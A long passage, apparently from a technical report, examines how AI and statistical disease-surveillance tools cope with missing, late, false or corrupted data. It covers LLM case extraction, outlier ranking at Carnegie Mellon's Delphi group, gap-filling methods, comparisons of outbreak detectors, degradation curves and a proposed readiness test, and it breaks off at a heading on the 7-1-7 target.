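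Voting improved the case counts only slightly. The best of the three models already had a precision of 72% and a recall of 59% when used alone. Two of the models are versions of Mistral, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Voting also can't detect a false report, because it only checks whether the models agree on what the text says. If an article reports 40 cholera cases that never occurred, all three models can correctly extract the number 40.

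These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably extract details more accurately. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, still had difficulty counting outbreaks. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested whether it could extract the right number from research papers. Precision was 83% and recall 100% for Lassa fever, but only 49% and 45% for Zika. Research papers usually distinguish one outbreak from another more clearly than news stories do, so the model might do worse on news.

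The Joint Research Centre gives several reasons for keeping people in charge. Language models can make things up, and it is hard to see how they reached an answer. They are slow to take in new knowledge, which could matter most when a disease is new. They can also spread medical misinformation, expose private data and worsen health disparities where data are poor. The error rates above also support human oversight. An analyst can catch a wrong case count by comparing the program's output with the original article, but catching a false article requires contacting people who know what is happening in the town.

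### Language models given false or contradictory reports

Some newer tools are meant to notice when sources disagree. *ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) describes a system in which separate AI agents search WHO reports, CDC data and research papers. A manager agent then looks for contradictions, such as a "low risk" WHO alert during a spike in deaths in CDC data. Even these two may not conflict, since the WHO alert might cover the whole world and the CDC data only the United States.

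Wattamwar and Akwafuo asked the system one question about mpox, using four combinations of OpenAI models. With GPT-4o in every role, it wrote 323 words and cited three sources, but its source list contained placeholders such as "Link to relevant studies". With GPT-5.1 as manager and o3 for the other agents, it wrote 2,962 words and cited 20 sources. The researchers compared the reports by length, sources and general quality. They did not plant a false report or measure how many statements were true, and a longer report with more citations could still repeat a false claim.

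Other researchers have created artificial signals for which they know the right answer. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* describes a test on social media posts about conjunctivitis, an eye infection. The researchers used real posts and also generated posts from templates, setting the type, size and severity of the outbreak in advance. The same method could produce false reports, although template posts are probably easier to classify than a convincing rumour.

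*AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* tested a tool called ERNIE partly by adding simulated signals to doctors' consultation records. This is a good way to test whether a tool detects outbreaks. Testing how it handles false reports would require adding signals that it should reject.

Evidence from medical question answering is easier to find but less relevant to these tools. *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on modified versions of early case reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika. These reports contain clinical details that a news story or post usually lacks. A model that recognises Zika from a doctor's description could still treat a false post about a Zika outbreak as true.

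In *EPIQAL*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,432 multiple-choice questions about epidemiology papers. For a third of the questions, they removed the paper's Discussion section, so the models had to work out the conclusions from the rest. The models struggled most with a different group of questions, which required combining several findings, and larger models were not always better. Because each group had different questions, comparing their scores can't show how much accuracy a model loses when part of a report is missing.

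None of these studies planted false reports in a news feed and measured how much the reports delayed a tool in detecting a real outbreak. A researcher could do this by running a tool on archived articles from the weeks before a known outbreak, with and without added false stories, and comparing the dates of the first correct warning.

The delay could be long even if analysts rejected every false story. Suppose a team can check 20 events a day and normally receives 15, so it checks a real outbreak on the day it appears. If a burst of false posts puts 60 events ahead of that outbreak, the team needs three days to clear them. It would then lose three of the five days that Koua says epidemic intelligence has saved.

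## Which safeguards limit the damage?

An agency can try to stop bad data at several points before they affect a decision. The table lists the main safeguards in the order that data reach them. Agencies can use these safeguards alongside nowcasts, which correct for late reports, and disease equations, which limit how far a forecast can stray.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
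| Checks at entry | Impossible values, totals that don't add up | Wrong figures that look plausible | Real cases, if the program deletes what it rejects |
| Anomaly detection | Sudden jumps and drops | Slow drifts, steady under-reporting | Staff time |
| Filling gaps | Occasional missing reports | Gaps that the outbreak itself causes | False confidence in estimated figures |
| Combining sources | A fault in one source | A fault that several sources share | More data to obtain and maintain |
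| Falling back to a simple rule or a person | Cases the main tool can't handle | Cases nobody recognises as such | Less detail, or a slower answer |

### Checks at entry

Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams*, give two examples of impossible values in COVID-19 data. A day's count of new cases can be negative when an agency lowers its running total, or larger than the area's population when several days' reports arrive together. A program can easily catch both, and they rarely need human review.

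Programs can also check whether figures agree with each other. *A global dataset of publicly available dengue case count data* compared weekly counts from the Americas with annual totals and investigated any differences. It blanked 151 of 24,440 rows while correcting running totals that had gone down. In England, comparing the number of records sent with the number received would probably have exposed the spreadsheet error on the first day.

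These checks require few resources, but they won't detect a clinic that hides 20 of its 100 cases. How the program handles rejected values also matters. A batch of late reports has the wrong dates but describes real patients, so deleting it removes the dating error but leaves those patients out of the data.

### Why Carnegie Mellon's alarms failed

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects American public health data and publishes them for health departments, researchers and journalists. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group's intake grew more than a thousandfold in three years. By 2023 the group received 3 to 4 million values a day in 200,000 to 300,000 series, such as one county's daily hospital admissions.

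Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) first tried a conventional alarm, which flagged any value too many standard deviations from its recent average. They report in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* that it produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Chance alone could explain many of them. In a normal distribution, about 0.27% of values fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 3.5 million values, a three-standard-deviation threshold would produce about 9,500 alerts a day even if there were no outbreaks or errors.

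A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but no single threshold suits every series, and nobody could keep retuning hundreds of thousands of thresholds as reporting changed. The alarm also gave every alert the same priority. When the alerts were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether little had happened that day or the thresholds were wrong. They gave up on the alerts and went back to browsing charts, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

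### How the ranking works

Delphi replaced the alarm with a daily list that puts the most unusual values first. Joshi, Townes and colleagues describe the method, which has four steps:

1. The program predicts each value from those on nearby days, giving the closest days the most weight, and measures how far the reported value is from the prediction.
2. It divides this gap by the usual spread of such gaps in the same series. It then multiplies the result by the logarithms of the region's population and of the number of values available, because reviewers cared most about large places with good records.
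3. It groups related regions, such as counties that use the same hospitals, and finds the highest score in each group on each day of a 28-day window. For the newest data, only the 14 earlier days are available.
4. It ranks each new score by the share of these group maxima that it exceeds.

With 369 groups and 28 days, there are 10,332 maxima to compare against. If a series constantly produces high scores, the maxima already include them, so another one doesn't stand out. In the summer of 2023, an average of 21 values tied for first under this method, compared with about 14,000 under an older ranking method.

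### What the reviewers do, and what the deployment measured

Reviewers start at the top of the list and decide when to stop. For each value, they can compare its data series with those for neighbouring regions, the wider area and the smaller areas inside it. They record the type of event, its severity and whether the flagged value was its source. They can also link several events into a larger one, as one reviewer did after noticing repeated rises in respiratory illness in several parts of Puerto Rico.

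Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, evaluated the full system for three months, with up to 5 million values arriving each day. Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as when they browsed charts, and five times as fast as with a prototype that had the ranking but not the new interface. Joshi (2025), in *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data*, reports that reviewers found about 200 significant outbreaks, data problems or changes in disease among 15 million new values a week, or about one in 75,000.

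The 54-fold increase overstates the benefit of the ranking. The paper's abstract presents it as a comparison with alert-based methods, but reviewers had already stopped using those, and the baseline was manual browsing. The new interface also made events quicker to record. A week-long test in 2023 measured the ranking more fairly. Reviewers looked at ten values chosen at random from those tied for first under the older method, then at the top ten from the new one. They found four times as many worth investigating among the new method's ten.

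Neither test shows how many events the system missed, because nobody checked the millions of values further down the list. Joshi and colleagues think missed events are far more common than misjudged ones. They didn't measure whether forecasts improved or health departments acted sooner. In about 14% of events, the program flagged a value close to the real source instead of the source itself, so automatically deleting every flagged value would sometimes delete the wrong one.

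Health departments had worried that AI would overlook less populous regions, and the weights in the second step partly justify that worry. When their values are equally unusual, a place with 10,000 residents and 30 days of data gets about a third of the score of a place with 10 million residents and 300 days. These weights date from 2023 and may have changed, since the team has typically modified the method every month.

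The ranking took about two hours a day on a single computer. Staff probably cost more than the computing, since the project involved three reviewers, three engineers and three methodologists.

### When a sudden jump is real

Joshi and colleagues note that an AI model might take several days to adapt when a new recording rule makes hospital admissions jump. A person who knows about the rule can recognise the cause at once, which is one reason health departments wanted a person to verify every result.

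Some users of Delphi's data wanted to remove unusual values before fitting their models. Researchers also do this with past data. For example, *Evaluating indoor residual spraying in Côte d'Ivoire* replaced two suspicious malaria figures from one district with estimates. In live data, removing unusual values can remove the first sign of an outbreak.

The district in the earlier example averages 100 cases a week and has a warning threshold of 130. A program caps each count at 20% above the previous week's capped count to suppress false spikes. The table compares a backlog of old reports with a real outbreak. Counts that trigger the first warning are in bold.

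| Cause and data used | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, raw counts | **180** | 100 | 100 | Week 1 (false) |
| Backlog, capped counts | 120 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Outbreak, raw counts | **180** | 220 | 260 | Week 1 |
| Outbreak, capped counts | 120 | **144** | 173 | Week 2 |

The cap prevents a false warning but delays the true one by a week. A 10% cap would delay it by two weeks. If the program instead capped every count at 130, the detector could never raise a warning, because no count could exceed the threshold.

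In week 1 the backlog and the outbreak both produce a count of 180, so no rule that uses only this series can tell them apart. The agency needs information from another source, for example by phoning the laboratory.

A program can clean the old data without changing the new count. FlaSH, an earlier Delphi program that Joshi and colleagues developed, replaces past outliers before it fits its prediction model, so that old errors don't distort the prediction. It then compares the newest value with that prediction and ranks it for a person to inspect. But the cleaning may also remove a real past surge, leaving the model with fewer examples of how fast a disease can spread.

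### Filling gaps

The best way to fill a gap depends on why the data are missing. If a courier loses a form, the loss has nothing to do with the number on it. But if a clinic that usually treats 100 patients a week is too busy to report in a week when it treats 300, filling the gap with its usual figure would hide the outbreak.

*Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay* gives the example of HIV records, where stigma may lead staff to leave the route of infection blank for men infected through sex with men. The recorded data alone can't show whether gaps depend on the missing values. Finding out usually takes outside knowledge, such as an expert's account of how staff collect the data.

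*Addressing missing values in routine health information system data* (Feng, Hategeka and Grépin, 2021) compared seven methods for filling in missing data, using data from 5,510 health facilities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that had reported every month for almost four years. The researchers deleted 5% to 30% of the monthly visit counts, filled the gaps with each method, and checked whether they could still estimate how visits changed when COVID-19 arrived.

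Of the methods compared for filling gaps in facility data, multiple imputation worked best. It fills each gap several times with slightly different plausible values, so that later calculations reflect the uncertainty about the missing data. With 30% of the data missing, though, every method gave results that differed from the true answer. Filling gaps with the average of other facilities gave biased results even when only 5% of the data were missing.

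The method health researchers use most often also performed badly. It excludes any facility with three or more missing months in a row, then fills the remaining gaps by drawing a straight line between the reported values. In the full national data, the exclusion rule would remove almost 30% of facilities. Health posts would probably be excluded most often, since they failed to send about 20% of their reports in 2020, compared with about 5% for health centres and hospitals.

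In *Handling Missing Data in COVID-19 Incidence Estimation*, Pham, Do and colleagues (2024) also tested seven methods on daily cases in a Vietnamese province. The best method changed during the pandemic. While the province was trying to eliminate the virus, *k-nearest neighbours*, which fills a gap from the most similar records, gave the most accurate estimates of incidence. As restrictions eased, the median of the previous 14 days was more accurate. After restrictions ended, with 25% to 30% of the data missing, k-nearest neighbours had an average error of between 21% and 32%, compared with over 250% for two other methods.

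In the Congolese data, k-nearest neighbours was one of the least stable methods. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but an agency can't rely on another study's ranking to choose a method. It can instead delete some of its own complete records and see which method recovers them best.

Neither study tested what happens when a value's size affects whether it is missing. *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data* (De Salazar, Lu and colleagues, 2022) came closer. By 27 March 2020, 53% of Madrid's 32,723 reported COVID-19 cases had no date for the first symptoms. The researchers estimated the missing dates from recent patients' reporting delays, then used a nowcast to add cases not yet reported. The estimated curve of symptom onsets peaked around 16 March, more than a week before reported cases did. But the curve became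 skewed when the researchers hid dates only from patients with short delays, or only from those with long delays.

In simulations for *Marginal Likelihood Inference for Fitting Dynamical Survival Analysis Models* (2026), researchers spread the missing event times evenly, although epidemic events bunch together. The resulting bias did not shrink as the population grew, and the stated ranges contained the true values less often.

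An agency can also leave missing data blank. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) describes a model that keeps simulating the epidemic through days without data and adjusts its estimate when the next report arrives. This works well for sewage samples that staff collect only on certain days. It is riskier when clinics stop reporting because they are overwhelmed, unless the model accounts for why the reports are missing.

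Software can also fill gaps without the user noticing. *Forecasting severe respiratory disease hospitalizations using machine learning algorithms* used data from a surveillance system that pauses every summer. By default, one common forecasting toolkit would have filled the pause with the last value recorded before it, creating a false plateau lasting months. The researchers entered zeros instead, which was reasonable because severe cases are rare in summer. Entering zeros for a winter shutdown would erase an epidemic from the data.

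### When several sources share a fault

Combining sources protects against a failure in one of them, but not against a fault they share. In March and July 2022, large spikes appeared in Nevada's COVID-19 counts while cases were falling. Joshi and colleagues show that the forecasts 30 forecasters submitted to CDC contained similar spikes. The forecasters used different methods but the same faulty counts.

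A short calculation shows why averaging didn't help:

**typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² ÷ number of models)**

If each of 30 models has an independent error of about 20 cases, their average has a typical error of about 3.7 cases. If a false spike in the input data also pushes every forecast up by 80 cases, the average will still be about 80 cases too high. The models would agree closely, which could make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

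Data sources can fail together. Suppose an agency tracks confirmed cases, the share of tests that are positive and the number of severe infections, and each measure fails in 10% of weeks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 19 years. If the failures all come from one laboratory computer that supplies all three measures, they fail together about five weeks a year. Adding data on sewage or emergency visits would help more than adding a fourth measure from that laboratory.

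Comparing places can also miss an error that they all share. If a state health department releases a backlog for every county at once, the counts will all jump together and the rise will look real. Comparing them with a neighbouring state or a different kind of data would be a better check. Weighting sources by their credibility, as Su and colleagues do with survey answers, also requires at least one source that doesn't share the fault.

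Data sources can also conflict when all of them are correct. Deaths usually rise after cases do, so a rise in cases without a rise in deaths may mean that an outbreak is new.

### Withholding an answer or giving a less certain one

When the data are too poor for the main method, a simpler one may still work because it has fewer parts that can fail, though it loses detail. FlaSH uses a basic outlier test for series with fewer than 60 past values. De Salazar and colleagues normally estimated a range of reporting delays, but when they had fewer than 30 recent patients to learn from, they subtracted the average delay from each report date.

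If no simple rule works, the agency can withhold the result or publish it with more uncertainty. Venkatesan, White and colleagues (2026) did both in *Estimating cumulative incidence from partially missing time series of respiratory viral infections*. They removed data from the start or end of past seasons of RSV, a common respiratory virus, and reconstructed the missing weeks using official hospital surveillance. If the gap included the season's peak, they gave no estimate. The table shows the results when the first quarter of each season was missing.

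| Source of records | Seasons with an estimate | Median error in season total | Missing weeks inside the 95% interval (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optum, over 60 million people | 6 of 6 | +13.0% | 52% |
| PharMetrics Plus, over 190 million | 6 of 6 | +10.8% | 44% |
| Kaiser Permanente Northwest, about 600,000 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The season totals might be good enough for a rough comparison of years, but the weekly intervals were far too narrow. An agency that published them would have given a less accurate answer and understated the uncertainty. Withholding estimates avoided that problem but left the smallest source with none. The researchers knew when the peak had occurred because they had removed the data themselves, but an agency with a real gap would have to infer the timing from another source.

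A tool's output can also be falsely reassuring. *Bayesian spatio-temporal modelling for infectious disease outbreak detection* (2025) tested a detector on meningococcal disease in 28 European countries. The detector found clear outbreak periods in every country except Luxembourg, where the estimated probability of an outbreak was always low. The researchers think this was because much of Luxembourg's data was missing. A map of these estimates would show Luxembourg as safe, when "unknown" would be more accurate.

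Withholding results most affects the places with the worst data. *The indirect impact of COVID-19 pandemic on inpatient admissions* filled gaps only for Kenyan hospitals that had reported in at least 11 of 39 months. That made the estimates more reliable but left out the hospitals that reported least. If Brazil's health ministry switched off its detector wherever a municipality failed the data quality check, those places would lose the warnings that still arrive on time.

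Withholding a poor result makes sense only if the fallback is better. If a district's clinics can't report and an allocation tool has no usable forecast for the district, the agency can give it a share based on its population. But if the tool treats the missing forecast as zero need, the district gets nothing.

The natural fallback for an outbreak detector is for someone to phone the local health office. In Brazil, this would mean about 1,600 calls in a typical week, or roughly 60 per state.

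## Which measurements show that a tool is ready for public health decisions?

To use a fallback well, staff need to know when to switch to it. They can judge this from a *degradation curve*, which plots the tool's loss, such as its average forecast error, against the severity of a data fault, such as the share of clinic reports that are missing. They can't judge it from the tool's accuracy on good data.

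### Reading a degradation curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to a percentage called the *relative loss*:

**relative loss = (loss with corrupted data − loss with clean data) ÷ loss with clean data**

Suppose losing 20% of reports raises model A's average error from 10 cases to 15, and model B's from 20 to 22. A's error grows by 50% and B's by only 10%, but A's forecasts are still more accurate.

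The table extends the example by assuming that both errors keep rising at the same rate. It also includes a simple rule that repeats the figure from the same week last year. The rule's average error is 18 cases, no matter how many of this year's reports are missing.

| Reports missing | Model A's error | Model B's error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 20% | 15 | 22 | 18 |
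| 40% | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| 60% | 25 | 26 | 18 |
| 80% | 30 | 28 | 18 |

Model B has a smaller relative loss than Model A at every level of damage, but an agency should never use it because the simple rule is more accurate even when no reports are missing. Model A is more accurate than the rule until 32% of reports are missing. This threshold is more useful to staff than the relative loss because they can compare it with the share of reports missing this week.

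How often each level of damage occurs also matters, because a few weeks of severe damage have little effect on a yearly average. Suppose no reports are missing in 40 weeks of the year, 20% are missing in ten weeks, and 80% are missing in two. Model A's average error over the year is 11.7 cases. Switching to the simple rule in the two worst weeks reduces that average only to 11.3, but it reduces the error in those weeks from 30 to 18. Those may be the weeks when clinics are too full of patients to send reports.

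Performance rarely declines in a straight line as input data get worse. In the earlier worked example, losing 5% of recent reports made no difference to the C2 detector, but losing 10% delayed its warning by a week. A test that compared only complete data with data missing 20% of reports would show the delay, but not how much data must be missing before it begins.

Relative loss is also unstable when the clean loss is close to zero. An allocation score that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 has tripled, although almost nobody is worse off. When both clinics in the earlier example under-reported, the score rose from 0 to 5, and the relative loss is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Relative loss also depends on the choice of score. Squaring the errors more than doubled the apparent damage in Müller and colleagues' poisoning tests. A relative loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the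 researchers also publish the two losses used to calculate it.

### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Main measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| How many beds to staff | WIS and interval coverage | Shortages in the busiest weeks |
| Whether to investigate a rise in cases | Detection delay at a fixed false-alarm rate | Outbreaks that the detector never found |
| Where to send supplies | Avoidable unmet need, which the allocation score measures | A region that bears the whole shortage |

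Bed planners need to know whether the misses fall above or below the interval. A hospital that staffs beds up to the top of a 90% interval will run short in one week in 20 if half of the misses fall below the interval. If under-reporting has pushed the forecasts down, all the misses may fall above it. Coverage could still be 90%, but the hospital would run short twice as often as planned.

The *share of decisions that change* shows whether a data fault makes a practical difference. Suppose a hospital opens an extra ward whenever it expects more than 50 admissions. It will still open the ward if a fault lowers the forecast from 80 to 60, but not if a fault lowers it from 52 to 48.

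The share of decisions that change can mislead when action is rare. If a detector should raise five warnings in 100 weeks and faulty data suppress all five, only 5% of the weekly decisions change, but the detector is useless. Evaluators should therefore count the warnings that faulty data suppress separately from those they add. They should also check which changes made the outcome worse, since a fault can improve a decision by luck, as it did in one of the two-place allocation examples.

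Averages and totals can hide a badly served region. Suppose ten districts each need 100 courses of a drug and the agency has 900. It could give every district 90 courses, or give nine districts all they need and the tenth nothing. Both plans leave an unavoidable total shortage of 100 courses, so both get an allocation score of zero, the best possible. Reporting the largest share of need that went unmet in any district would show the difference, since it is 10% under the first plan and 100% under the second.

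That figure has to come from a reliable count of need. If a district needs 100 courses but reports needing only 50, and the agency sends 50, the agency's records will show no shortage. The worst-served district may then appear to be one of the best served. A survey or a detailed audit of a few clinics could reveal the error.

### Why a fast outbreak detector can look better than it is

In *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, Texier, Alldoji and colleagues (2019) compared six outbreak detectors and five ways of combining their results. They simulated places averaging 1 to 30 cases a day and added outbreaks of 10 to 100 cases, each lasting 12 days and following the shape of a real norovirus outbreak. About a tenth of all days fell within an outbreak.

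One detector, EWMA, uses a running average that gives recent days the most weight. Another, CUSUM, adds up the excess over the expected count, so several slightly high days can together trigger an alarm. Majority voting raises an alarm when most of the detectors do. Logistic regression uses past outbreaks to set the weight given to each detector.

| Method | Outbreaks detected | Mean days to detection | Share of the outbreak's cases that occurred by detection | Alarms that were correct | Ordinary days with a false alarm |
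|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA | 89% | 5.28 | 41% | 37% | 5% |
| CUSUM | 83% | 5.10 | 47% | 49% | 13% |
| Majority voting | 82% | 5.30 | 49% | 61% | 1% |
| Logistic regression | 65% | 7.15 | 59% | 90% | Under 1% |

CUSUM detected outbreaks fastest on average, while EWMA needed the smallest share of an outbreak's cases to detect it. The first three methods differed by less than five hours in average detection time, but they differed much more in false alarms. In a year with about 329 ordinary days, CUSUM would raise false alarms on about 43 of them, EWMA on 16 and majority voting on three. A health department that chose CUSUM for its speed would detect outbreaks only slightly sooner and would send staff out on many more false alarms.

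CUSUM's 49% share of correct alarms also makes it look more accurate than it was. Texier and colleagues averaged the shares from 20 datasets, and CUSUM's false alarms were probably concentrated in some of them. Pooling the alarms from all 20 datasets suggests that only about 28% of CUSUM's were correct, compared with about 40% of EWMA's.

A detector that raised an alarm on a random fifth of days, without using any data, would "detect" 93% of 12-day outbreaks, on average around the fourth day. It would beat every method in the study on both the share of outbreaks detected and speed, although nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

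The study's *timeliness score* has the same weakness:

**timeliness score = 1 − (detection day − first day of outbreak) ÷ length of outbreak**

An alarm three days after a 12-day outbreak begins scores 0.75. A missed outbreak scores zero, so a detector can't improve its average by missing the difficult ones. But false alarms don't reduce the score, so a detector that raised an alarm every day would score a perfect 1.

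Texier and colleagues also calculated two measures that combine speed with false alarms. EWMA scored better than CUSUM on one (0.87 against 0.83) and worse on the other (0.59 against 0.66). Such measures summarise performance over many false-alarm rates, including rates too high for any health department to handle. It is simpler to decide how many false alarms staff can investigate, adjust every detector to that rate, and compare their delays and missed outbreaks. Lyu and colleagues did something similar when they allowed their detector a 5% false-positive rate.

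How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the disease. In the hardest of three scenarios examined closely, an outbreak added ten cases over 12 days to a place with about three cases a day. EWMA found 98% of these outbreaks, in about five days, but only a quarter of its alarms were correct. CUSUM found 29%, typically after 11 days, and 96% of its alarms were correct. For a disease as dangerous as Ebola, EWMA might be worth the extra work of checking false alarms, but it probably isn't for the common cold.

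Texier and colleagues recommend combining detectors with a Bayesian network, which learns the probability of an outbreak for each pattern of alarms. In one simulated setting, the probability was 81% when only CUSUM raised an alarm and 5.4% when only EWMA did. About 90% of the trained methods' alarms were correct, compared with 51% for the best single detector. But the network missed about a third of outbreaks, so the recommendation suits an agency with few investigators better than one that must detect every outbreak.

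The simulations contained no missing or late reports. The training data for the combined methods closely resembled the test data, a similarity that a real agency can't rely on. All six detectors used the same counts, so any error in the counts would affect all of them.

### A five-step readiness test

*Readiness* means evidence that a tool improves a stated decision under the data faults that users should expect. The evidence could come from a test with five steps:

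1. Write down the decision, the measure and the result that would count as a pass. A health department might require a detector to find 80% of outbreaks with at least 50 cases within a week, with no more than two false alarms a month. Choosing the pass mark first prevents evaluators from picking one that the tool happens to meet.
2. Replay past seasons using the data as first seen, and score the results against later figures.
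3. Damage the replayed data at several levels of severity. Remove whole clinics as well as scattered days, and take more reports from poorer districts and busier weeks. Repeat each level many times with different random choices.
4. Give the same damaged data to whatever the agency uses now, and to a simple rule such as dividing supplies by population.
5. Run the tool on live data alongside staff, without acting on its results.

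The third step should start with the agency's own records of what has gone wrong. Replayed data already contain the usual delays, so adding them again would make the test too harsh. The added damage should be worse than usual, such as a laboratory that sends nothing for three weeks.

The fourth step is difficult because current practice often includes informal work that no database records. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a health department that learns of many outbreaks by telephone. They suggest logging the calls so that evaluators can compare them with other methods. Without such a log, a new detector may get credit for finding an outbreak that a doctor had already reported by phone.

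The fifth step can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a laboratory that renames a field in its files. Buehler and colleagues recommend recording how staff learned of every outbreak, what they did after each alarm, how much time it took and which outbreaks they recognised late. Staff running the old system shouldn't see the new tool's results during the trial. If they act on those results, the comparison will make the tool look less useful than it is.

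A silent trial is a weak test of how many outbreaks a detector misses, because outbreaks are rare. If a detector finds all ten outbreaks in a trial, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. Texier and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,100 outbreaks per detector to measure the rate to within three percentage points. A city with four outbreaks a year would take 275 years to collect that many. The detection rate must therefore be estimated mostly from replays and simulations, while the silent trial checks that the detector works with real files and staff.

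A silent trial also cannot show that people benefit, because nobody acts on the results. To measure the benefit, an agency could introduce the tool in some randomly chosen districts before others, as Sierra Leone did with its medicine tool. It would also need to keep testing the tool afterwards, because reporting changes. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, a paper on the ethics of AI in disease surveillance, treats oversight as lasting from the first definition of the problem until an agency retires the tool. It also calls for local validation at the thresholds an agency will use, "rather than headline accuracy alone".

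### What simulated epidemics can and can't test

Few agencies have enough recorded outbreaks for the second and third steps, so some of the outbreaks have to come from simulations. *Reservoir* contains 500,000 simulated outbreaks, each with the true infections and the figures an agency would have seen.

The program first adds random scatter to the daily count of infections:

**variance of reported count = true count + true count² ÷ *r***

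The value of *r* varies between simulations and is typically about 50. For a day with 1,000 true infections, an *r* of 50 gives a standard deviation of about 145. The program can then add any combination of the weekend drops, laboratory errors, delays and under-reporting described earlier.

The laboratory fault gets worse when there are more cases. On busy days, the program multiplies the count by this fraction:

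**fraction kept = e^(−0.2 × (load − 0.8))**

The load is the day's number of cases divided by the number on a busy day, which only 10% of days exceed. The formula applies when the load is above 0.8. With twice as many cases as on a busy day, the laboratory loses about 21% of them on top of its other errors. The data are therefore worst at the peak of the epidemic, a pattern that deleting reports at random wouldn't reproduce.

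A researcher can switch on each fault separately to measure its effect. In practice, though, faults often occur together. A clinic that is short of staff, for example, may send fewer reports and send them late. Tests of single faults could miss the combined damage.

*Reservoir* is less suitable for testing allocation tools. It applies the faults to the total count for all areas, so one area can't report well while another reports badly. By default, two-thirds of the simulations have only one area and none has more than three. A researcher could avoid both limits by choosing more areas and applying the faults to each area's stored infections separately.

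The dataset also keeps one reported series for each outbreak, while an agency sees a new version every time late reports arrive. To replay the data as first seen, a tester would have to create those versions. None of the four faults represents people who misreport for gain. The default settings discard epidemics that die out almost immediately, so a detector would be tested on too few of the small clusters that cause false alarms.

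The developers list other gaps. Simulated people don't become more careful as risk rises, hospitals never run out of beds, and the populations don't match those of particular countries. The missing limit on beds could matter a great deal, because admissions in a real epidemic may level off once hospitals are full, and a forecaster could mistake that for the peak.

Testing a model on data from the simulator that produced its training data would also be too easy. Mantis, a forecasting model that public health agencies in several countries use, was trained entirely on data from the simulator *Reservoir*, so more *Reservoir* data would contain the same kinds of faults as its training data. Its developers report high accuracy on 16 real diseases, which is better evidence, but a test of readiness would also need faults that *Reservoir* doesn't produce.

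Buehler and colleagues suggest adding simulated outbreaks to real historical data whenever possible. The real data include holidays, gaps and odd coding habits that a programmer might not think to simulate, and the simulated outbreaks have known starting dates.

### What official guidance asks for

CDC's basic guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance date from 2001. The document, *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* by German, Lee and colleagues, lists nine qualities to assess: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value, representativeness, timeliness and stability. To assess data quality, evaluators can count the blank or "unknown" answers and compare a sample of records with medical files or patient interviews. The guidelines set no limit on blank answers, so evaluators set their own standards after reading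 the scientific literature or consulting specialists and the people who use the data.

The guidelines require measurements to relate to action. In one study, health officials typically learned of a case of *Shigella*, a contagious gut infection, 11 days after the patient fell ill. The guidelines describe this as too slow, because two more rounds of infection could already have occurred. In Kentucky in 1983, health workers spent $4,299 contacting doctors to ask about hepatitis A. They found nine additional cases and prevented an estimated seven more by treating contacts, at a cost of about $614 per case prevented. An agency could judge an AI tool the same way, by comparing the cost of its warnings with what they prevented.

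Buehler and colleagues' framework, which CDC published in 2004, deals more directly with outbreak detectors. It divides the time from exposure to public health action into stages, so evaluators can see where delays arise. If reports take nine days to arrive and the detector needs one more, a faster detector can save at most a day. According to the framework, reporting delays also bias the data and weaken detection. It suggests measuring the percentage of records that are complete on arrival and again after a period such as 48 hours.

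The framework doesn't set a required level of accuracy either. Buehler and colleagues argue that the right balance between missed outbreaks and false alarms depends on the threat, the value of early action and the staff available. That is a good reason not to impose one required level on every disease and place, but an agency can still set its own before a test. Buehler and colleagues also ask designers to state the sensitivity and specificity they want.

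The newer documents are more general. CDC (2024) updated the program evaluation framework that the 2001 guidelines drew on, and calls the new version "nonprescriptive". CDC (2026) followed with an action guide that distinguishes program evaluation from surveillance. The older guidelines are still in use. *Surveillance Evaluation Matters* (2026), an editorial in a journal on outbreak investigation, cites the 2001 CDC guidelines and a 2006 WHO guide.

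That guide, WHO's *Communicable disease surveillance and response systems*, covers the design and evaluation of national systems. WHO has also published quality criteria for early warning systems that use climate data, and a July 2025 report from a workshop on evaluating public health analytics. The national benchmarks in WHO's *Surveillance* track whether countries follow international standards and regularly analyse and share their data, so a country could meet them while using a tool that fails whenever a fifth of clinics stop reporting.

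Neither of CDC's surveillance guides sets a pass mark for performance on corrupted data, and an official one is hard to find anywhere. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* describes a 2026 commentary in which physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten say that agencies are deploying many AI tools while validation standards remain fragmented.

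Without a common standard, local evaluators set their own. In Ghana, *Evaluation of the performance of the Influenza-like Illness (ILI) surveillance system* adapted the CDC guidelines for one district of Greater Accra. It graded the system "useful" for at least three yes answers to four questions and "not useful" for fewer than two, which left a system with exactly two ungraded. The questions included whether the system detected epidemics, but a yes-or-no answer can't show how the system's performance changes as data go missing.

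### The 7-1-7 target

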